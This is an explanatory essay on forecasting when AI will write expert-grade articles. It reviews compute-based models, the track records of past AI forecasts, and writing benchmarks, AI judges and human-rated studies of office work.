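Developers can already supply the computing power and, for most tasks, the data, but they still need the algorithm. Erdil estimates that people have used 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations so far. He assumes that finding the algorithm will take between that amount and 10⁴⁵, with an equal chance for every tenfold increase in between. Starting from 10³⁰, there are 15 such increases. He expects total computation to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which is three of the 15, or a 20% chance. He halves this to allow for the model being wrong, which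 gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks this is too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running the model.

The estimate depends on the end points. Starting from 10²⁶ makes the first estimate 3/19, or 16%, and if the search needs at most 10⁴⁰ operations, the chance starting from 10³⁰ rises to 30%. Sarma and colleagues similarly criticize models based on computing power in general, because estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude and modest changes in the assumptions can move the predicted date by decades. Erdil's case against extrapolation is also stronger than his case for reasoning from first principles. He cites failed extrapolations, but his best-known example of reasoning from first principles is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, which can't be judged yet.

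Erdil doesn't mention writing articles, but a human-level AI could write an expert-grade one, so the chance of AI doing so by 2030 should be at least his 10% estimate for human-level AI. That hardly helps a forecaster choose between, say, 30% and 70%.

Erdil does use Moravec's paradox, as Ho did, to predict which tasks AI should master first. Evolution has had a very long time to refine perception and movement, so the brain has highly efficient algorithms for them that AI struggles to match. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are probably not very good at it. Erdil therefore expects AI to reach human level first where it has more data than people do and less of an algorithmic disadvantage. He names scientific reasoning as a likely early case, disagreeing with economists who had treated scientific skill as protection from automation.

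The paradox supports opposite predictions about articles. People have been writing for only about five thousand years, and developers have an enormous supply of text to train on, so writing looks like a task AI should master early. But a good explainer also depends on guessing what a stranger already knows, what will confuse them and what will bore them, and people have been making guesses like these for as long as they have lived in groups. Ho used the paradox to explain why AI might be slow to learn a task he finds easy, while someone following Erdil could use it to argue that writing is the kind of abstract skill machines learn quickly. The paradox can't be used to predict whether AI will master writing before or after other tasks until someone identifies which part of the work is holding AI back.

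Articles also fit neither of Erdil's two kinds of task. Claude's draft shows that AI can write them to some extent, so by Erdil's account extrapolation should be the better method, but there is no trend to extrapolate.

### Judgement, with some discipline

That leaves Ho's own method, unaided judgement. It can use everything the formulas leave out, such as the particular faults in Claude's draft, but nobody else can retrace the step from the reasons to the number. Another author with the same reasons might have given 15% and 2031.

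Sarma and colleagues explain why it is hard to know how far to trust such judgements about AGI. No forecast of its arrival has come due, so nobody has a track record. Someone who is well calibrated on precise questions about the next few months may not be on vague ones about the next few decades. AI researchers know the technology but have no training in forecasting, while skilled forecasters lack the technical knowledge, and there is no evidence on how to weight the two groups. Small changes of wording can also change the answers a great deal. In one survey, researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

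They rate predictions of specific dates as a low-robustness signal and the general shift towards earlier dates as a high-robustness one. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they will be.

Some of these problems are smaller when the target is an article. Ho's first date is the end of 2026, and anyone can repeat his test in an afternoon. Someone forecasting article writing can build a track record within a few years, as long as the question is clear enough to score. Sarma and colleagues observe that prediction platforms have to choose concrete criteria so that their questions can be scored, and that these narrower targets probably make the platforms' dates earlier than those in surveys. A platform that asked whether readers prefer an AI article would also get earlier dates, because that question is easier to settle than whether an author would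 put their name to the article.

Forecasters can make their judgement more disciplined by starting from an outside number and saying how far each piece of evidence should move it. This is easiest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Counting elapsed time from ChatGPT gives 22% by the end of 2026 and 48% by January 2029. Ho's evidence would have to cut the odds by a factor of about five, from 0.28 to 0.053, to lower the first figure to 5%, and raise the odds by about a tenth to bring the second to 50%.

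Those two adjustments can be defended together. A draft that an expert would throw away after forty comments is strong evidence that AI won't write expert-grade articles in the next eleven months, but weak evidence about the next three years, because several generations of model will appear in that time. Since the adjustments are explicit, a critic can dispute either one. Someone who thinks Ho was an unusually strict judge could use a factor of two instead of five, which would give 12% by the end of 2026. Someone who thinks companies have little reason to improve writing could lower the 2029 odds too.

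It also helps to collect forecasts from several people before they confer, because averaging can cancel out individual biases only if the forecasters haven't already swayed each other. If four or five Epoch authors had each tried Ho's test with an article of their own, they would have given a better starting point than he could alone, and their disagreement would have shown how much the 5% depended on Claude and how much on Ho.

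## How accurate have judgement-based forecasts of AI progress been?

No forecast of AGI has come due, but enough shorter-range AI forecasts have come due to show how far off they were and in which direction. Most of these are about benchmark scores, because such forecasts can be checked against published results, and only a few are about writing.

### Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned an early set of forecasts from members of Hypermind, a forecasting platform. The two main benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. He recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the first results were at the far upper end of what the forecasters had thought likely. Steinhardt and the experts he talked to had also expected less progress. According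 to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in his contest for 2023 again predicted too little progress, and experts predicted even less.

A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of predicting events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the chance that each group gave to what AI systems later achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

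| What happened | Experts' chance | Superforecasters' chance |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Giving a 10% chance to something that then happens isn't a mistake in itself, since one in ten such things should. Doing it four times out of four looks much worse, but the table may show something closer to one large error than to four. All four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, so anyone who didn't expect that was likely to underestimate all of them.

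The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Only the no-change rule can be applied to expert-grade articles, since there is no trend to extend, and it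 predicts that AI still won't be able to write one.

### Forecasts for 2025

The article that Ho asked Claude to rewrite, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, covers a survey of people who follow AI more closely. AI Digest ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and recruited the 421 participants mainly through X and its own newsletter (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). About three-quarters had some experience in AI, most of them five years or less, and half of all participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

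They made predictions for the end of 2025. Two rows of the table have two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems, human experts = 1 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
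| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The last column shows the share of forecasters whose range contained the result. Between 111 and 149 people per question gave a range they were 80% sure would contain it, so the share would be 80% if they were perfectly calibrated. The share averages 81% over the five benchmarks, although the OSWorld figure may predate a correction that raised the result from 66% to 73%. For revenue, the share is only 58%.

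Cybench was the one benchmark where the median forecast was badly wrong. Ho read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and found two likely causes. Some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend in the scores. Many also thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Claude's draft gave a different explanation, that cybersecurity tests get less public attention.

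Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified for sensible reasons. The tasks suited the new reasoning models, companies competed for the top score, and benchmark scores tend to climb quickly once they start to rise. Ho thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that the score didn't end up closer to 90%.

Ho also overestimated progress on FrontierMath. In May 2025 he expected the score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and he thinks even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast, but the actual score was 40.7%. He says he read too much into o3's sudden jump from 2% to about 25%. This is only one forecast, but it's a reason not to assume that Ho is usually too pessimistic.

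Three other questions were more like his forecast about articles, because they asked for the chance that something would happen by a date and the outcome depended on somebody's judgement. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median chance was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1:

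$$\frac{(1-0.60)^2 + (1-0.65)^2 + (1-0.30)^2}{3} \approx 0.26$$

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The median forecasts did no better than that, though three questions are too few to prove much.

Revenue was the largest miss, partly because the starting figure was out of date. But many respondents assumed revenue would triple at most, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, tripling would have given $19.2 billion. Ho thinks forecasters probably did worse on real-world outcomes partly because they had less good data to extrapolate, which is also the problem with forecasting articles.

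Even the better forecasters erred in both directions. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 and Thomas Larsen 16th, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The project's forecasters did well on Cybench, but Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and Larsen on RE-Bench, both by expecting too much. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, another forecaster reviewed her own answers and found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected them later, so knowing that someone is optimistic about AI doesn't help much in deciding whether to trust their date for expert-grade articles.

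### A panel of experts at the end of 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

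The score came from only 15 problems, as a reader points out in a comment, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three. Progress looks slower if one counts the problems that at least one model could solve, which rose from three to five. The forecast was still too low, because the panel was predicting the best score by a single model, and 14% of 15 problems is about two.

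This panel's forecasts were much less accurate than those of AI Digest's respondents a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but people who answer a newsletter's survey about AI benchmarks probably follow the scores more closely than a panel that includes economists and policy researchers.

### What researchers expected of writing

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about future milestones, according to its *FAQ*. The 2016 survey included two writing milestones. The median forecast was 2026 for an essay for a high-school history class that would get high grades and pass a plagiarism detector, and 2049 for a novel or short story good enough to make the *New York Times* bestseller list.

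Chatbots were writing competent school essays by 2023, so the first date was about three years too late. Researchers' later forecasts weren't much better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says experts still expected the history essay to take years even after the surprises on MATH and MMLU.

An expert-grade article falls somewhere between those two milestones, which researchers in 2016 predicted would be 23 years apart. It is harder than the essay because newsletter readers want to learn something new. A bestseller has to be far more than competent, but unlike an article, it doesn't need accurate figures. The only writing forecast that can be checked so far is for the essay, the easier milestone. It supports the view that researchers underestimate AI writing, but doesn't show how large the error is for articles.

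The 2023 edition, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents. They gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could make a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. The song forecast uses the indistinguishability standard for creative work, and its date is close to Ho's median for an article.

Researchers have also repeatedly brought forward their date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, lists the median dates as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The largest shift came in the fourteen months before October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's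 release. Unbiased forecasters should move their dates later about as often as earlier, but these moved earlier all three times. The latest date may still be too late, since researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to and are probably underrepresented among the 1,580 respondents.

### Dates that moved later

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, have instead recently moved their dates for AGI later. Sarma and colleagues note that the site's forecast for AGI had fallen from 50 years away to five years away in 2025, or around 2030. By 26 July 2026, the site's date for the first general AI system was October 2032, so the expected wait had grown to more than six years. The exact shift is uncertain because the five-year figure is a round number.

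This isn't proof that the 2025 date was wrong, since nobody will know that until the event. It does show that forecasters who had brought their dates forward for years came to think they had gone too far. Other groups moved earlier in the same period. A post by the AI Futures Project on 10 November 2026 puts an AI researcher as capable as an AI company's own staff in 2027, as reported by Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

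These forecasts use different definitions, which accounts for some of the gap between 2027 and 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an even later median date of 2050 among experts who assume that AGI arrives this century. Under its demanding definition, AI has to beat a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

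### Do the errors carry over to articles?

Most of the forecasts that can now be checked were about benchmarks, and there is no benchmark for expert-grade articles. Whether Ho's dates are likely to be too late therefore depends on why forecasters underestimated AI progress on benchmarks.

Forecasters may have misjudged how quickly language models improve in general. They underestimated progress in mathematics, reading comprehension and cybersecurity, which have little in common except the models. Revenue also grew faster than they expected, and training on tests can't explain that. Their date for AI writing essays was too late as well. Some respondents got Cybench wrong because they reasoned from how hard the tasks looked, and people tend to forecast articles the same way. If forecasters did misjudge the general pace of improvement, AI will probably write a good article sooner than Ho expects.

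The other possibility is that benchmark scores rise quickly because companies train for them. Forecasters who underestimate that effort will underestimate the scores, but their error tells us little about progress on a task that companies can't measure. If so, the ability to write a good article could lag far behind the scores, as Ho expects. His article on the 2025 survey quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as quickly as the optimists predict, but more useful only as quickly as the pessimists predict. Ho thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception.

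Revenue is weaker evidence about articles than it looks, because companies can earn it from programming without their models getting better at explaining a survey. The essay is closer to the task of writing articles but is only a single case. A forecaster like Ho also has less bias to correct. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was close on most benchmarks, and Ho's own FrontierMath forecast was too high, so a correction based on the 2022 tournament would probably be too large for him.

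Errors about unmeasured tasks are also harder to notice. The State of AI Report (2026) grades its prediction from the year before that a film made with significant use of AI would win major audience praise and cause a backlash. An AI-made short won a public vote, and the cinema chain AMC declined to show it after a backlash, but the report still describes broad audience acclaim as "unestablished". A forecast about articles could be similarly hard to grade if editors disagreed about whether the articles were expert-grade.

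The Forecasting Research Institute has dealt with vague questions by asking its panel to predict how panellists will later vote on them. These predictions need careful reporting. Readers discussing the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that it had presented predicted vote shares as probabilities, and the institute changed the wording. Editors could settle whether AI writes expert-grade articles in the same way, by agreeing now to vote on a set of AI drafts at the end of 2028.

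If Ho's forecast is too pessimistic, his median date is more likely to be wrong than his figure for the end of 2026. The tournament's worst forecast was for the Olympiad gold, which was three years away, while most of AI Digest's forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead were close. The expert panel is a partial exception, since its figure for 2026 was also too low.

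## Can benchmark scores stand in for the missing trend?

How much Ho's dates need correcting depends partly on whether any existing measure tracks article writing. Researchers publish scores for several related abilities, and a forecaster could extrapolate one of those instead. This only works if the score rises as article writing improves, and if the forecaster knows how far a top-scoring model is from writing an article an expert would publish. The closest candidates are benchmarks of creative and everyday writing, and ratings of how well AI does office work.

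### How a computer scores writing

A writing benchmark has to score thousands of texts, and human readers are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use an automatic scorer. An AI judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade a text against a list of questions, called a rubric, or to pick the better of two texts. A reward model is a model trained on pairs of texts in which people have marked the one they prefer. Training adjusts it until it gives the preferred text the higher number. In the usual design, if texts A and B get the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers A is

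$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Researchers test either kind of scorer on pairs of texts that people have already judged, counting how often it favours the text people chose, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

Researchers at the technology company ByteDance and the research group M-A-P built a test of this kind, WritingPreferenceBench, described in *Beyond Correctness* (2025). They wanted pairs of texts without obvious mistakes, so that the scorer would have to judge the quality of the writing. Two creative writing instructors drafted outlines for 51 genres, from poetry to advertising copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, and twenty language models answered each prompt five times. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.

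Eleven trained annotators then scored the remaining answers from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, their scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths weren't very different. This left 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese.

The automatic scorers did badly. Four reward models that output only a number agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average, and fourteen AI judges agreed 53.9% of the time. Judges that reasoned at length before answering did no better. The best judge, ByteDance's own Doubao-1.5-Pro, agreed with them on 68.7% of the English pairs. The reward models' average may be slightly off, because the results table gives two of them identical English scores in seven of the eight broad genres, which looks like a copying error.

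A third type of scorer, a reward model that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict, did better. The 81.8% given for this type in the paper's summary is the English score of the best of three such models. The average of all three over both languages is about 65%.

Non-fiction is the genre closest to an article. The four reward models that output only a number agreed with the annotators on 55% to 64% of the non-fiction pairs, a little better than their overall average. The best reasoning model agreed on 91% of the English non-fiction pairs. So at least one automatic scorer could pick the better piece of non-fiction fairly reliably in 2025, though it is hard to know in advance which scorer will do so. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better.

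### What a poor scorer does to a trend

A scorer that is right slightly more than half the time can still rank models correctly if it sees enough texts, but it shrinks the differences between them. Suppose expert readers would prefer a new model's writing to an old model's in a share *q* of comparisons, and an automatic scorer agrees with those readers in a share *a* of cases, whichever text they prefer. The scorer will then favour the new model in a share

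$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

of comparisons. If experts prefer the new model nine times in ten and the scorer's agreement is 53.9%, the new model wins only 53% of the automatic comparisons. A large improvement in the writing would look like almost nothing. With 81.8% agreement the new model would win 75%.

This is a pessimistic case because the researchers removed the easy pairs. Scorers can tell two models apart much more easily when one makes plain mistakes more often than the other. *Beyond Correctness* reports that reward models score 95% on an older benchmark, RewardBench, which tests for safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. But a scorer that is given only the text would miss most of the many errors in Claude's draft of Ho's article, because they were claims that could only be checked against the survey data.

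Every text in WritingPreferenceBench also came from a model, so the benchmark can't show how AI writing compares with an expert's. The median score of the preferred English texts was 3, the top mark, which means "suitable for publication". That label is weak evidence that models already write at an expert's level, because the annotators were scoring short creative pieces for a professional annotation service and didn't have to publish them in a magazine.

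### A scorer that may reward the wrong things

EQ-Bench's creative writing test is one of the better-known writing leaderboards. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, the third version gives each model 32 prompts three times each, and an AI judge grades the answers against a rubric and compares them in pairs. Surge AI reports that the judge is based on Claude 3.7 and that it agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". If that figure were typical, scores would tend to fall as writing improved. By the formula above, a model that experts preferred 90% of the time would win only 44% of the automatic comparisons.

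The phrase "as little as" suggests that 43% is the lowest figure Surge found and that the average is higher. Surge also gains commercially if people distrust automatic scoring, because it hires human experts to label data for AI companies, as Contrary Research's *Surge AI* describes, and runs a competing leaderboard.

Its examples are still useful because anyone can read the texts and disagree. One prompt asked for a short story about moving from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi 2 Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote a story that has four metaphors in its first five sentences and a narrator who ends up with a law degree and an ex-wife. Surge's expert writers unanimously preferred the plainer story by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The EQ-Bench judge preferred Kimi's on seven of nine criteria, including following instructions and avoiding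 clichés. These outweighed the two on which it favoured Gemini, avoiding verbosity and avoiding "poetic overload".

Another prompt asked for a text message to end a relationship. The judge preferred a version with headings and numbered reasons, citing its clear organisation as one reason. Surge chose both examples to make its case, so they don't show how often this happens, but they illustrate how the score could mislead a forecaster. A model can gain points by adding more of the features the judge associates with good writing. The same problem can arise with articles. A scorer that rewards clear organisation would probably favour Claude's draft for Ho, which looked fine until he checked it.

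### The search for a long series with human judges

If automatic scores are unreliable, the obvious alternative is a leaderboard with human judges. A forecaster would want at least a year of comparable scores from it, and preferably several years.

Keeping automatic benchmark scores comparable over time is also hard. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a benchmark in which each model writes 500 stories of 400 to 500 words, each with ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a setting. Seven AI judges used to answer sixteen questions about each story, which gave a score from 0 to 10. By August 2025 the benchmark had scored 50 models this way. Its developer then switched to comparing stories in pairs. The new ratings depend on which models are in the pool, so a model's rating can change even if its stories don't. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" and has frozen its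 copy at the last absolute scores.

Surge AI's own leaderboard, *Hemingway-bench*, uses human judges. They are professional writers, including screenwriters, speechwriters and copyeditors, who compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The prompts cover creative, business and everyday writing, from bedtime stories to emails to a landlord. The judges had made more than 5,000 comparisons by the time Surge AI described the method. The leaderboard now ranks 35 models, from Amazon's Nova 2 Pro with 754 points to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 1,118.

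When the leaderboard opened, the leaders were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the model Ho tested. The two Gemini models now have about 1,054 points. If the points work like chess ratings, a model that is *D* points ahead wins a share

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

of comparisons, so the judges would prefer Claude Fable 5 to the best of the original leaders about 59% of the time. Other comparisons show how uneven the movement has been. OpenAI's models gained 106 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to winning 65% of the time. Anthropic's Opus models gained 31 points between versions 4.5 and 4.6, and then only 9 more by Opus 5, which is well within the margin of error.

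This is probably the best available measure of how professional writers rate AI prose, but its scores cover less than a year, because the original models include some released in December 2025. It also ranks models only against each other, with no human writers, so a forecaster who knew that the best model would gain another 60 points next year still wouldn't know whether that was enough to match an expert.

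Arena, a website formerly called LMArena, has run for much longer. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On 4 June 2026 Arena released the full history of its leaderboards. The history covers almost three years, so it meets the requirement for a long record with human judges. On 22 November 2026 the creative writing leaderboard had 425 models (Arena, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,525 points, 4 more than the next model. By the chess rating formula, voters would prefer it to the runner-up 50.6% of the time.

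Arena's voters are less demanding than Ho. Surge says they often spend only a few seconds on a vote, which favours confident prose and polished formatting, although Surge is a competitor here too. Companies can also enter many models, which may help them learn what the voters like. Arena has since added a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference, which suggests that votes alone didn't adequately measure accuracy. As on Hemingway-bench, the pool contains no human texts.

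Arena could easily fix this last problem by mixing a fixed set of human articles from 2020 into its comparisons. Suppose voters preferred them to the best model's articles 70% of the time. The human articles would then be 147 points ahead, and if the best model gained 50 points a year, it would catch up in just under three years. These numbers are invented, but with real ones a forecaster could extend a trend to a definite endpoint. That endpoint would be the preference standard, which AI could reach well before an author would be willing to use the draft.

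### GDPval and the meaning of parity

Office work is further from article writing, but OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares AI output with what human professionals produced for the same realistic job tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPval covers 44 US occupations. Ho writes in his Epoch AI post that building it took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars.

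Ho reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on the benchmark soon after OpenAI released it, and he thought Claude Opus 4.6 would probably do even better. But he saw only muted effects of AI on the economy, and he takes this as a sign that tasks clean enough for a benchmark are a poor guide to real work.

The economic argument is weaker than it sounds, because AI could have become good at these tasks before companies reorganised their work around it. Mertens and colleagues make this distinction about their own data. They gave the models all the information each task required, which a company may find difficult or costly to do, and they warn that the final steps of deploying a system can be expensive, particularly for small firms. A muted effect a few months after parity could therefore mean either that AI is less capable than its scores suggest or that companies have not yet adapted to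 it.

Ho's trial is better evidence for his view. Opus 4.5 failed at a real office task when it couldn't write him a usable article. GPT-5.2, another leading model of the same generation, came out a few weeks later and matched professionals on GDPval. The two tests also used different standards. GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's, which is close to the preference standard, while Ho asked whether he would use the result.

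Another reason GDPval can't serve as the missing trend is that the best models have already reached the threshold. At most, a forecaster can treat that as a precursor to expert-grade articles and guess the delay. If Ho's median is right, the delay is about three years, but that figure comes from his forecast, so nobody can use it to check the forecast.

### Sixty thousand ratings of office work

Mertens and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech have the closest thing to a real trend for open-ended work that people judge. The July 2026 revision of their study covers 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do. They used GPT-4 to pick tasks on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%, and GPT-5 to write one or more scenarios of about 150 words for each. The scenarios include preparing three restaurant bills after the till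 has failed and designing a nine-month programme to develop future managers at a factory.

The researchers had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answer the scenarios in no more than 700 words. They recruited American workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each worker first confirmed that a scenario was realistic, then rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks or implausible estimates of how long the task takes. The final dataset has 60,845 ratings.

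The workers rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A score of 1 to 3 means the answer needs substantial or complete rework, and 4 to 6 means it is useful after editing. A score of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits, and is counted as a success in the main results. A 7 is minimally sufficient, an 8 matches an average worker, and a 9 is better than an average worker.

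In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded on more than 70%. Mertens and colleagues project that success will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, which might slow for reasons such as the rising cost of computing power.

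They also report the two higher pass marks:

| Pass mark | Share of all answers that reach it | Projected share by 2030 | Time for the failure rate to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60% | 88–97% | 2.2–2.8 years |
| Average worker (8 or more) | 49.7% | 85–96% | 2.3–3.1 years |
| Better than average (9) | 27% | 78–91% | 3.2–4.5 years |

The length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months at the lowest pass mark and every 1.6 months at the highest. Mertens and colleagues write that progress is "even faster" at the higher marks, which is true by this measure, but the failure rate falls more slowly at those marks. They prefer to measure progress by success rates, because the doubling time becomes very short whenever success hardly depends on length.

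In the study by Mertens and colleagues, making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate by only about 7 percentage points, a much smaller drop than in METR's time-horizon data. They compare this pattern to a rising tide, in contrast to a wave that suddenly breaks over one group of tasks. If articles follow the same pattern, the share of AI drafts that an editor would accept will rise gradually, with no particular month in which AI becomes able to write them. The forecast date will then depend on what share counts as success.

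### How close the ratings come to an article

The study groups its results by job family, and writers, editors and reporters belong to "Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media", along with designers and musicians. In this family, 57.4% of the models' answers succeeded, across 3,955 ratings of tasks that take a person 14 hours on average. That is slightly below the overall 60% and slightly above the 55.6% for computer and mathematical jobs. Ho expects AI to improve at writing more slowly than at coding, and there is no sign of that here. But the models could only answer in text, so workers probably judged programming answers by how they read, without running any code.

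The same limit matters more for writing. A 700-word answer is much shorter than a typical newsletter article, and it can't contain the work for the longest tasks. The factory programme, for example, takes a person a week, but the model only has to describe its design. A worker can accept a good description without knowing whether the week's work would have been any good. This may be one reason long tasks look almost as easy as short ones, though Mertens and colleagues note that most answers were well under the limit.

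Raters could also check most answers using only the scenario. In the restaurant example, the worse answer charged each half of a half-price $12 plate of calamari at $6, when it should be $3. In another scenario, a hotel manager needs a weekend rota of no more than 760 hours. The weaker answer said the rota complied but gave no total. The stronger one listed shifts totalling 514 hours, and the sum is correct. Checking Claude's account of a forecasting survey, however, takes a reader who knows the survey.

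Ho's result looks odd beside these ratings. For the best models, Mertens and colleagues fitted the curve

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}, \qquad x = 0.438 - 0.308 \log_{10} T + 0.411 R$$

where *p* is the chance that a worker accepts the answer, *T* is the time the task takes a person in minutes, and *R* is the model's release date in years after January 2023. An article that takes two or three days is roughly a 20-hour task. For a model released when Opus 4.5 was, in late November 2025, the formula gives a 66% chance of an answer that needs no edits. Ho gave forty comments and still wanted to start again, which on the workers' scale would be somewhere from 1 to 3.

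One failure is consistent with a 66% chance of success, since about a third of such attempts should fail. Release date and task length explain very little of the variation between individual ratings in this study, so the average for all 20-hour tasks is a poor guide to any single one. The failure more likely happened because an article for Epoch's newsletter is harder than most tasks in the sample and Ho's pass mark is higher than a 7.

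### How the pass mark moves the date

The formula can show how much difference the pass mark makes. It measures success in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and these rise by 0.411 a year. A success rate of 60% is 0.405 in log-odds, 49.7% is −0.012 and 27% is −0.995. So moving the pass mark from 7 to 8 costs 0.417, which takes the models

$$\frac{0.417}{0.411} \approx 1.0 \text{ year}$$

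to make up. Moving it from 7 to 9 costs 1.400, or about 3.4 years. The table applies these delays to a 20-hour task, with three choices of how often the AI has to succeed.

| Pass mark | Succeeds half the time | Succeeds 80% of the time | Succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | March 2024 | August 2027 | August 2029 |
| Average worker | April 2025 | August 2028 | August 2030 |
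| Better than average | August 2027 | January 2031 | December 2032 |

The earliest and latest dates are almost nine years apart, although they come from the same ratings and rate of progress. AI drafts reached a bare pass half the time in 2024, but they aren't expected to beat an average worker's four times in five until 2031.

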